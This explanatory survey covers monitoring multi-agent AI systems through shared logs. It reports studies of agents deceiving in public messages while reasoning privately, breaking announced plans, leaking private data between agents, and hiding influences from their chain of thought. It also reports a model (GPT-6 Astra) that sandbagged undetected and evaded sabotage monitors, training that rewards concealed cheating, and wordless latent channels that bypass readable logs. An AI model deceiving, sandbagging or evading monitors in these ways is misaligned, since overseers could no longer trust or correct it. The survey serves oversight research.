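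A change of outcome can also mislead an observer when the new outcome is correct. In one task, agents had to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago between 2014 and 2023. They failed because the web pages they had extracted lacked the data. After a restart they still lacked it, but they guessed 30 percent from general weather patterns, and the automatic marker accepted the answer. If somebody had deleted a log entry before that restart, the entry would have looked like the cause of the failure.

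*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) allows for this randomness when it tests decisions agents make after reading a message board. It gives the same agent the board with chosen messages deleted and samples its decision again. It counts a predicted reduction as confirmed only if the rate of the behaviour falls by at least half and the 95 percent confidence intervals of the two rates do not overlap. In other runs, it deletes messages at random to check that shortening the board doesn't cause the effect.

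Suppose the kitchen robot goes to the oven door in 18 of 20 runs with the full log, and in 2 of 20 without the line about the oven. The 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated by Wilson's standard method, are 70 to 97 percent and 3 to 30 percent. These don't overlap, so the line passes. If the experimenter ran each version only three times, and the robot went to the door in three runs with the full log and one without the line, the intervals would be 44 to 100 percent and 6 to 79 percent. These overlap, so the experimenter could not rule out chance.

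Deleting one entry can also understate its importance, because other entries may contain the same information. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore removes every repetition of a point from an agent's context. It compares the result with that of a sham edit to measure how much of the effect comes from rewriting the text itself. It takes three samples per condition, enough to estimate an average over many cases but too few to reveal much about any single case.

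Two entries can also each be sufficient without repeating each other, as with the spill and the man's request for a cloth. Deleting one line at a time would then wrongly suggest that neither mattered. *Shapley values* avoid this mistake by averaging how much an entry changes the outcome over every possible order of adding the entries. Adding the spill first raises the chance of fetching a cloth from 0 to 1, but adding it after the request changes nothing, so its Shapley value is one half. The request's value is also one half.

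*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values for steps that interact in this way, and tests its method on artificial runs whose causes are known. Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical, because twenty entries form more than a million subsets and each would need several runs. The software therefore estimates the values from a sample.

A convincing replay can show that the line about the oven changed the robot's destination at that decision. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* points out that such a replay does not identify a unique reasoning process inside the agent, or prove that every message in a deleted group was necessary.

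### How often readers find the fault

Replay requires a working copy of the system, so developers usually begin by reading the log. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created the Who&When dataset to test whether language models can read the logs for them. It contains 184 logs of failed attempts by teams of agents to answer questions from GAIA and AssistantBench. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 of the logs come from teams that an algorithm assembled for each question, and 58 from the hand-built Magentic-One.

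For each log, the reader must name the responsible agent and the *decisive error*, the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts set the correct answers and discussed uncertain cases until they agreed. They were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their own first labels.

Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of using GPT-4o as the reader. GPT-4o read the entire log at once, judged one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the error. Reading the entire log at once worked best for finding the agent, and judging one step at a time usually worked best for finding the step. The table shows results when the reader did not have the correct answer to the original question, along with the best results from 2026.

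| Reader | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, entire log | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, entire log | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| CHIEF with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.8% | 45.6% | 72.4% | 29.3% |
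| Adaptive Influence Graphs with Claude Opus 5 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

GPT-4o often identified the right agent, but in three of the four cases it was worse than a random choice at finding the right step. On Magentic-One logs of 93 steps or more, it almost never found the right step with any method. Its combined answers were still useful, because every method correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents caused the most failures overall. This can help a developer decide what to improve first.

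The newer scores come from Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. Most of the improvement on the assembled teams came from using a better model to read the same kind of log. Their method also adds a map of the run. One agent divides the log into actions, notes what each received and produced, and links actions where a later one reused something faulty from an earlier one. Another agent starts from a suspicious action and follows the links backwards, moving the blame only if the original log supports the link. In the kitchen example, where the camera model mistook vinegar for water, this agent would go from the shopping model's entry to the planner's, and then to the camera model's.

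On the assembled teams, the map and the guided search raised Opus 5's accuracy on steps from 46.4 to 55.2 percent, or 11 more logs out of 125. The layout of the log mattered far more for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Its accuracy rose from 20.6 to 48.4 percent when Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without changing the information in the log.

They also report that the complete method came within three steps of the error in 84 percent of these logs. The logs have at most ten steps, so this is easier than it sounds. In Magentic-One, which is closer to the long-running systems people want to oversee, the best readers found the exact step in only 17 of 58 failures.

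Chen and colleagues' collection includes full inputs and a copy of the system that readers can rerun. Using both, but without the correct answer to the task, the best method identified the right component 61 percent of the time and the right step 28 percent of the time. Early mistakes in Magentic-One were especially hard to find. A reader with the full records identified 8 percent of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of a run and 52 percent of those in the last third, probably because the effects of a bad plan often appear only much later.

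These scores shouldn't be compared directly with those on Who&When, because the two collections assign blame differently. Suppose a checking agent should have caught the camera model's mistake about the vinegar but missed it. Who&When would blame the camera model, since correcting its entry would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker missed the mistake.

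Human experts also disagree, which limits the score any reader can achieve. Luan and colleagues had three people independently mark the earliest step that needed repair in each of their 536 failures, and all three chose the same step in 74 percent of them. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that such disagreements can be reasonable, because annotators make different assumptions about how the agents should have solved the task. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, therefore keeps several annotators' judgements and also scores the reader's explanation.

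Other research classifies failures by type. The best-known scheme, MAST, appeared in 2025. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes its data as more than 1,600 labelled runs from seven frameworks. MAST has 14 types of failure in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the result. A planner that ignores the camera model's report belongs in the second group. According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), MAST's automatic annotator agreed with experts 94 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. The 94 percent is less impressive given that these figures imply about 74 percent agreement by chance alone.

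MAST's developers based it on systems with a shared workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that some of MAST's failure types, such as needlessly repeating a step, do not arise when every agent keeps its own context. Agents with separate contexts can also fail in ways MAST does not cover, such as when their records contradict each other.

TRAIL, also from 2025, has 20 categories of error. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) gave the same panel of language models either TRAIL's categories or 29 categories derived automatically from failed runs. To compare the two sets, it grouped the labels into reasoning, planning and system errors. The panel's agreement with experts, measured by kappa, was 0.52 with TRAIL's categories and 0.68 with the derived ones. A fuller procedure, in which the models cited passages and discussed their labels, reached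 0.73. The choice of categories can therefore affect how reliable a reader appears, even when labels are compared only by these three broad groups.

### Private data in messages between agents

An observer can also use the log to find behaviour that doesn't show in a correct final answer. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a medical scheduling agent that sent another agent a patient's complete medical record to produce an ordinary appointment confirmation.

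The researchers tested five language models on 1,000 invented tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business. Each task came with a store of private data, typically 29 fields, of which the agents needed about three. They counted a leak when one of the other fields appeared in the final answer, in a message between agents or in the agents' shared memory. To find leaks, they searched for planted markers and known formats such as card numbers, and used a language model to detect paraphrases.

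| Place checked | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final answer from a single agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer from a team | 27.2% |
| Shared memory of a team | 46.7% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Any of the three places in a team | 68.9% |

Teams leaked less private data in their final answers than single agents did, but they passed it around internally. A check of final answers alone would have missed the leak in 41.7 percent of all runs, or about 61 percent of the runs with a leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7 percent as a share of violations, though it is a share of all runs. Every leak they found in shared memory accompanied one in a message or the final answer, so checking the memory too would not have identified any more runs with leaks.

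Agents' messages contained leaks in 28 percent of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96 percent with Mistral Large. Both models are now old, and current ones may behave differently. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks without attacks, messages contained leaks in 28 to 35 percent of runs, a lower rate than in the main test. Differences between the tasks seem a likelier explanation for this gap than the attacks in the main test. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the higher rate to those attacks, but messages leaked just as often in the main test's attack-free runs, at 69 percent.

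A leak in this sense means that one agent gave another more data than the task required, whether or not an outsider obtained the data. Such leaks create more places from which an outsider could take it. On 120 tasks, a filter that masked unneeded fields in messages and memory reduced internal leaks from 31.5 to 2.4 percent. It also lowered the share of tasks completed from 78.6 to 73.9 percent, mostly because it blocked information that the agents needed.

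Recording more increases the risk of exposing private data, because a log that lets auditors find private data in messages also contains that data. In a test of operational logs, which included the agents' reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet left private data in the log in 85 percent of its runs.

### What it costs to record and review everything

A complete read record can be much larger than the shared log. The kitchen log grows by about 11,500 lines a day. If the planner reread the whole log whenever a line was added, and the software saved a copy of everything the planner read, the copies would total about 66 million lines in a single day. Saving only the entry numbers would avoid most of this storage, but would work only if nobody edits or deletes the entries afterwards.

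Checking the record adds further costs. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe a bank whose agents verify new customers and look up their credit histories. They consider it impractical for the bank to keep and process every model call, reasoning step and message. Several companies may also hold parts of the record without sharing them. They report that one set of Anthropic's automatic checks on model outputs initially added 23 percent to computing costs. Anthropic later cut this to about 1 percent by running a cheap check on every output and an expensive one only on those it flagged.

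People still have to review the difficult cases. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent 84 hours on 184 failures, or about 27 minutes each. A language model is faster, but it uses more tokens when it reads carefully. On the Magentic-One logs, GPT-4o used about 17,000 tokens per failure when it read the entire log at once, and it found the right step 4 percent of the time. When Zhang and colleagues had it pick out the likely agent first and then judge that agent's steps one by one, it used 149,000 tokens per failure and found the right step 12 percent of the time.

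Srikumar and Nguyen recommend matching monitoring to risk, so that an agent checking loan applications is monitored far more than one summarising meetings. They also advise companies not to log every reasoning step and tool call. This is reasonable for low-risk work, but it may leave out information that observers need. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, readers without the agents' inputs found far fewer of the decisive steps. Agents whose mistakes would be serious probably need full input records, even if nobody reads most of them until something goes wrong.

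Article 12 of the EU AI Act will set minimum record-keeping requirements for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. These systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people recognise when a system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the provider after release and by the organisation that uses the system. Other articles require the provider and that organisation to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

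The Act gives an exact list of required log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Their logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 does not mention messages between agents or what each agent read. It does not make clear whether a bank could comply by recording only the time and result of each credit decision.

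## How far entries match what produced them

An operator may have a complete record of what every component read and wrote and still draw the wrong conclusion, because a model can write an entry that misstates its reasons. Suppose the kitchen planner posts "Fetch the cloth from the sink." That entry is the last of three layers:

| Layer | Who can read it | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Internal computation | Nobody, at least not as sentences | The network favours the sink because "cloth" and "sink" often occur together in its training text |
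| Private chain of thought | The developer, and sometimes the operator | "The sink is closest. There may not be a cloth there." |
| Entry | Every component, and anyone who opens the log | "Fetch the cloth from the sink." |

The planner's chain of thought is unfaithful because it cites distance, which had no effect on the choice. The log entry also leaves out the doubt the planner expressed in its chain of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a separate term, thought-response consistency, for how well a model's reasoning matches its final output. Either problem can occur without the other. A model can give its real reasons in its chain of thought and hide them in the log, or it can repeat in the log a reason that never affected its choice.

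### Hints that models use without mentioning

Researchers can't read a model's internal computation directly, so they change something in its input and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) did this with 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. All six hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as influential, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on it.

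The models switched 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently better. It also varied with the kind of hint:

| What the hint claimed | Switches acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
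| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to first place, caused too few switches to compare. Among the others, models most often disclosed hints that involved breaking rules, which is useful to a monitor looking for cheating. They least often disclosed hints that encouraged them to agree with an expert or with themselves. In a shared log, that could hide why an agent adopted another agent's claim.

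These percentages depend heavily on the method. A second way of judging the same text gave 82.6 percent overall, and for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3 and 98.9 percent. The hints follow an earlier paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young reports that it found acknowledgment rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, probably in part because the newer hints were more explicit. A model may also switch answers by chance, and with only one run per condition, such a switch would count as a concealed influence. The exact rate is uncertain, but both studies found that models often leave out something that changed their answer.

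### OpenAI's evaluations and GPT-6 Astra

Someone overseeing agents may care more about whether the reasoning reveals bad behaviour than about whether it is complete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 tests of this, in 24 environments. Some resemble the hint experiments. In others, a monitor has to work out which steps a model took to solve a problem, such as which theorem it used, or predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

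A monitor that flags everything would catch every case, so the score also counts false alarms:

*g*² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of real cases the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases it does not flag. The score is the product of the two, so a monitor that flags 90 percent of cheating and 20 percent of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because its specificity is zero.

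In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that read only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly and was easier to monitor, but it needed more computing power. Results were very poor on one test of whether a model was trying to please the user.

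OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used the hint. This helped monitors, but mainly when they could read the new chain of thought as well as the answer. An operator who asks an agent to explain its log entry may therefore learn less from the reply than from the chain of thought that precedes it.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, reversed some of this progress. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking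 text, and suggests the risk may mostly involve tasks that need little reasoning.

OpenAI points out that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that told the model to evade. But the model's system card, the technical report released with it, also reports a decrease on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests, in a passage quoted by *Astra is hard to monitor*. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as saying the decrease is "substantial" and occurs across most output lengths.

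Forkast puts Astra's control over its chain of thought at 60.9 percent and Sol's at 16.1 percent. These figures don't measure how much monitorability fell. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kind of control and the test.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. On more than 54,000 simulated programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If the monitors that raised those flags read the chain of thought, some of the improvement could come from Astra revealing less there. According to the system card, as quoted by Transformer, if the model covertly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Such underperformance could also distort the tests of the model's monitorability.

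### What agents reason in private and post in public

The second gap matters more for shared logs, since most readers of a log see only the entries. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) studied it in a simulated company on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Personal agents for four employees had to divide two tasks among the employees. Alice and Carol had each told friends in confidence that they wanted to avoid a colleague, Bob, because of repeated harassment, but one of them had to work with him on the first task. The system instructions barred the agents from revealing what employees had shared privately, but another agent, which chaired the discussion, kept asking for reasons.

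An agent could therefore lie, reveal the secret, refuse to explain, or give in and take the task with Bob. Taraz and colleagues ran this ten times with each of seven open-weight models, whose private reasoning they could read. Of the 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol, 135 tried to avoid Bob:

| Explanation in public messages | Agents |
|---|---|
| False claim, after private reasoning acknowledged it was false | 20 |
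| False claim, with no such acknowledgment | 21 |
| True statements presented as the real reason when they were not | 66 |
| No deception | 28 |

A typical false claim was that Alice was especially well prepared for the second task, when her messages showed the opposite. All 21 agents that made a false claim without acknowledging it had read the fact that contradicted it earlier in the run. An observer with a record of what each agent had read could have caught these claims without access to their private reasoning.

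A statement counted as misleading only if the agent's private reasoning showed, at least implicitly, that it had picked a substitute reason. With the 20 acknowledged false claims included, private reasoning diverged from the public explanation for 86 of the 135 agents, or 64 percent. That reasoning was often confusing. In 18 of the 20 acknowledged cases, the agent then argued its doubt away, and in 12 it ended up treating the false claim as true. A monitor that looked only at the agent's final conclusion would have missed many of these cases.

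A further experiment involved no false statements. A colleague asked Alice's agent for a meeting at 4pm, and Bob then proposed the same time for his first meeting. In eight of ten runs, GPT-5.6 Sol used the earlier request as a fixed commitment that ruled out working with Bob. When Alice had no reason to avoid Bob, agents usually asked the colleague to move the meeting. A person checking the log against Alice's calendar would find nothing wrong, because the deception can be seen only by comparing the two sets of runs.

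Confidentiality instructions reduced the share of agents that revealed the wish to avoid Bob from 71 percent to 29 percent under the standard instruction and 1 percent under a strict one. But they also reduced the share that deceived nobody, from 38 percent to about 20 percent under either instruction. When Taraz and colleagues then told agents never to lie, about 30 in 100 still made false claims, and the number that did so without acknowledging it in private rose from 9 to 16. The effect is small, but it suggests that telling agents to be honest can make their private reasoning less informative without making their public messages more truthful.

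All of the results in *Trilemma* come from one scenario, designed so that no choice satisfied every demand, so the rates don't show how often agents deceive in ordinary work. Games provide more variety, and in many of them deception is a way to win. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent privately knows which room is deadly. In one run it planned to steer the others away without revealing how it knew, and noted that a "gut feeling" would be plausible cover. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 1,100 games of *Among Us*, in which hidden impostors try to avoid exposure. The agents mostly used vague or evasive language instead of outright lies, and it rarely helped them win.

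Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between agents' plans and their announcements in *When Agents Lie*. Groups of five agents played six economic games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted. In one game, diners split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive meal, but everyone would do better if all ordered the cheap one. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 percent of its announcements in that game. Across all games and models, the rate ranged from 0 to 98.6 percent.

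In the games with the most broken announcements, the intention to break them had appeared in the private plan more than 90 percent of the time. But when GPT-5.2 broke announcements in a game where one player has to volunteer to take a loss, the intention had appeared in its plan only 4.5 percent of the time, so a monitor reading the plans would have had almost no warning.

Breaking an announcement can benefit the group. In the restaurant game, Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4 percent of its announcements by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. Behaviour could also change quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of that game but only 6 percent in the second, after it had seen the results. Ten rounds are too few to predict how agents would behave over weeks in the same group.

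These private plans were text that the agents wrote on request, which may differ from their chain of thought. In *MafiaScope*, Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) use software to privately question copies of agents playing Mafia after every public statement. The answers never enter the game, so the questioning doesn't disturb it. An operator could question a copy of a log-writing component in the same way, but its answers would also be model-written text and might not match the computation that produced them.

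### Reasoning that a model has to write down

One reply to these results is that some tasks require a model to write out its reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, based on the design of the transformer, the usual kind of language model. A transformer produces each token by passing information upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result from the top can reach the bottom layers again only if the model writes a token and reads it back, so a long sequence of steps, each depending on the one before, must pass through written text.

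As a simplified example, suppose a model can carry out at most *d* successive steps in one pass and a task needs *k* steps. The model then needs at least *k*/*d* passes, rounded up, and has to write down an intermediate result between passes. With *d* = 100, a 250-step task needs at least three passes and two written results. An 80-step task fits in one pass, so it needs no written results.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently hard tasks, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand it. This readability depends on habits that models learn from human text, and nothing in the architecture prevents a model from using words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues also accept that a model might write only the harmless-looking steps and do the incriminating ones internally, and that some dangerous actions need little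 reasoning.

Changing the architecture can also raise *d*. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly before writing a token. If looping raised *d* to 500 in the example, the 250-step task would need no written intermediate results. Several of the experts Fortune cites worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

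Even when a model must write its reasoning, it may leave out something that affected it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, distinguish four levels of necessity:

| Level | What the written reasoning is necessary for |
|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing, since the model might reach the answer without it |
| 1 | Reaching the answer |
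| 2 | Taking account of the particular factor that the monitor is looking for |
| 3 | A sustained stretch of reasoning mainly about that factor |

They tested small open models on tasks such as diagnosing thyroid disease. To find out how often a patient's sex had influenced correct diagnoses, they compared prompts with and without it:

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

Here *p*₁ is the share of correct answers with the patient's sex in the prompt and *p*₀ the share without it. If these were 50 and 40 percent, sex would have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers, and a monitorable chain of thought should include that influence at least that often. For Qwen3-8B, the measured minimum share of correct answers influenced was 19 percent for sex and 24 percent for an item about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The model almost never mentioned either influence, even in cases where it had less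 than a 1 percent chance of answering correctly without writing its reasoning.

Bürger and colleagues then took reasoning written without one of these items and added the item just before the answer. This produced only 7 percent of the full effect for sex and 14 percent for thyroxine. Most of the influence therefore came through the written reasoning, although the text didn't mention it. The researchers expect monitoring to become reliable at level 3, where the model has to think about the factor at length. A plan to sabotage a project unnoticed might reach that level, but a slight preference for one supplier probably would not. The tests used harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters, so they don't show which level a dangerous plan by a larger model would reach.

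### Facts must pass, but motives need not

Korbak and colleagues discuss the reasoning of a single model. Their argument partly extends to a shared log, because one component often needs a fact that only another has. Suppose that a cloth is equally likely to be in any of four places, and only the camera model can see which. Let *F* be its location, *L* the log, and *a* the place where the planner sends the robot. If the log is the planner's only source about the cloth, the data-processing inequality applies as it did to captions:

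*I*(*F*; *a*) ≤ *I*(*F*; *L*)

A planner that always chooses correctly needs two bits of information about the location, so the log must contain at least that much. If the team reliably succeeds, an observer knows that this information is somewhere in the log.

This requirement does not apply to motives. Suppose the owner has hidden a birthday present in the living room and privately told the planner to keep the robot out. The planner writes "Clean the kitchen first." The robot needs to know where to clean, but it can do the job without knowing why. Similarly, in *Trilemma*, the team could have divided the tasks as soon as one agent agreed to work with Bob, whatever reasons anyone gave.

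A log is also better evidence about what agents know than about what they want, because doing the task tests the facts they record but not their motives. If the camera model logs the wrong location for a cloth, the robot won't find it there, and other components can trace the error. But the kitchen still gets clean even if the planner gives a false reason for cleaning it first. Agents could be required to include a reason in every entry, but success at the task would be no evidence that those reasons were true.

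Even for facts, the argument holds only if the agents want one another to succeed and the log is their only way to share information, as with captions. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested a case where neither condition held. Three agents, each with a private clue, traded on the answer to a yes-or-no question. In some markets they could also post public comments. In 99 percent of markets, the agents' public comments were on average shorter than their private notes. Allowing comments didn't make the final price more accurate.

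The agents had a reason to keep their clues private, because a trader profits from knowing what others don't, but shorter comments alone don't prove that they withheld anything. In the two easiest versions, the typical market still gave the correct answer a probability close to 1. The agents' trades had moved the price, which revealed their clues without anyone stating them. An observer who read only the comments would have missed how the information spread.

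Agents that cooperate on something harmful have to tell each other what each needs to know to do its part. This gives an observer a better chance of noticing the harm than if one agent worked alone, but each message may look innocent. For example, one agent could ask a second to unlock the back door at three o'clock and a third to switch off the hall camera. Neither helper needs to know the purpose, so an observer has to infer it from the two instructions together.

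### Training on the text that a monitor reads

A developer who finds cheating in a model's chain of thought might train the model by penalising it whenever a monitor flags that text. This can remove the evidence without removing the behaviour. Suppose that training gives these invented rewards:

| What the model does | Reward for the result | Penalty from the monitor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
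| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Training strengthens whatever behavior earns the highest total reward, which here is cheating without writing about it. If the model had to write about cheating to cheat, the honest option would earn more. The penalty therefore does the most damage on tasks the model can do without writing down its reasoning.

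Developers can create similar pressure unintentionally. Korbak and colleagues list rewards for short, well-styled or inoffensive reasoning, which shape the text directly. Training a model to produce acceptable final answers may also indirectly make its reasoning look more acceptable, because the same network usually writes both. If developers repeatedly fix the cheating that monitors find and then train again, the remaining cheating will tend to be the kind that monitors miss.

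Evidence is mixed on how much reinforcement learning, which rewards models for good results, reduces monitorability. OpenAI followed two large reinforcement-learning runs and found no material loss. However, according to Young, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* found that models that learned through such training to exploit hints for reward mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time. Astra's lower monitorability came later, and OpenAI's overview doesn't attribute it to a particular change in training or architecture.

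OpenAI says it treats the chain of thought as a private space where a model can write anything without punishment. It has released its evaluations for others to use and added the results to the system cards of earlier models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the same tests to another model. *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends adopting common standards and making monitorability a key factor in development and release decisions. Korbak and colleagues suggest, for example, that a developer could return to an earlier version of a model if monitorability drops during training. They make no recommendation on whether to show users the full reasoning, since complaints about it could push developers to train it to look safe.

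OpenAI released Astra despite the decrease. The company says it relies mainly on the model's alignment and uses monitoring as an additional layer, which now covers all outside use of Astra with tools. It still calls preserving monitorability a core goal, but says the results show a need for ways to check alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought.

Under these policies, developers try not to reward or punish reasoning directly. A shared-log entry, however, is an ordinary output, and developers routinely train outputs to be helpful, polite and harmless. Entries are therefore subject to the kind of direct training that OpenAI tries not to apply to the chain of thought, and agents trained to produce logs that reviewers like could learn to write reassuring entries about work that went badly.

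## Communication outside the readable log

Components can also coordinate without leaving a readable entry in the log. They can exchange vectors instead of words, shorten their language until people no longer understand it, or leave messages in places that nobody records. People can check a misleading log entry against other records, but these methods leave them no readable entry to check.

### Passing a cache instead of a sentence

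When the camera model writes "A mug lies on its side", it converts its internal state into tokens, one at a time. The planner then converts those tokens into its own internal state. Two models can skip both conversions if the software copies part of one model's state into the other.

The part that software usually copies is the *key-value cache*. As a transformer processes text, each layer computes two vectors for every token, a key *k* and a value *v*. For each later token, the layer computes a query *q* and compares it with the stored keys:

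*w*ᵢ = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ / √*d*)

result = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

Here *d* is the length of the vectors. The key determines how much weight an earlier token gets, and the value is what that token contributes. The model caches both so that it doesn't have to compute them again. If the planner receives a compatible cache from another model, it can use the contents much as if it had processed the text itself.

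Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, combined the caches of two different models. Both models first process the same question. A small neural network, the fuser, then takes the receiver's cache *C* and the sender's cache *S* at matching layers and adds a correction to the receiver's:

new *C*ₙ = *C*ₙ + *F*ₙ(*C*ₙ, *S*ₙ)

A gate for each layer determines whether the correction applies. The researchers trained the fuser on 500,000 examples and left both language models unchanged.

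In the main tests, a receiver model with 0.6 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. It averaged 37.0 percent alone, 42.6 percent with an analysis written by a similarly small model, and 48.0 percent with that model's cache. On one benchmark, the exchange took 0.45 seconds with caches and 1.6 seconds with text, of which the sender spent 1.3 seconds writing its 80 tokens.

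The second model contributed less to this gain than it first appears. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the receiver without a sender, it averaged 41.5 percent. When they trained a fuser that used the receiver as its own sender, the average was 46.4 percent, and using a different sender added only about 1.5 points to that. The text version had no comparable training, which may partly explain its lower score.

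### Agents that reason without words

In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) removed text from the agents' reasoning as well as their messages. In one version of their system, LatentMAS, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence, all running on the same model. Normally, a model uses the vector from its last layer, its final *hidden state*, to choose a token, then takes that token as its next input. A LatentMAS agent instead feeds the vector back in, after a fixed matrix has made it resemble an ordinary input. The system works best with about 40 to 80 of these steps. The software then places the agent's whole cache in front of the next agent's, and only the solver writes text.

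If the team that worked out how much rice ten people need had used this method, its log would contain only the answer, 675 grams, and not the cook's mistake or the discussion that corrected it.

Across nine benchmarks, LatentMAS was on average 2.8 percent more accurate than a text-based team with the same sequence of roles. When specialists instead reported to a summariser, the gain was 4.6 percent. The paper's more prominent figure of 14.6 percent compares LatentMAS with a single model. LatentMAS also ran about four times as fast as the text-based teams and produced 71 to 84 percent fewer tokens. On a mathematics contest with 30 problems, one model used 8,953 tokens instead of 38,596, and its score rose by the equivalent of one problem.

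Zou and colleagues also calculate how much text the vectors could replace. They assume that each of the *d* numbers in a vector can record one of three values. A series of *m* vectors can then take 3^(*dm*) forms, while *n* tokens from a vocabulary of *V* can take *V*ⁿ. Text can distinguish as many messages only if

*n* ≥ *dm* log 3 / log *V*

For Qwen3-4B, one of the models tested, this comes to about 236 tokens per vector. This estimate of capacity depends on the three-value assumption, and agents may use very little of that capacity.

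Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested whether the final agent in LatentMAS uses what the others send. They ran it with the correct message, with no message, and with a message produced for a different problem from the same benchmark. If *A* is accuracy, the total effect of the message splits into two parts:

*A*(correct) − *A*(none) = [*A*(other) − *A*(none)] + [*A*(correct) − *A*(other)]

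The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Benchmark and model | Total effect | Effect of a message about another problem | Added by the correct content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-4B | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
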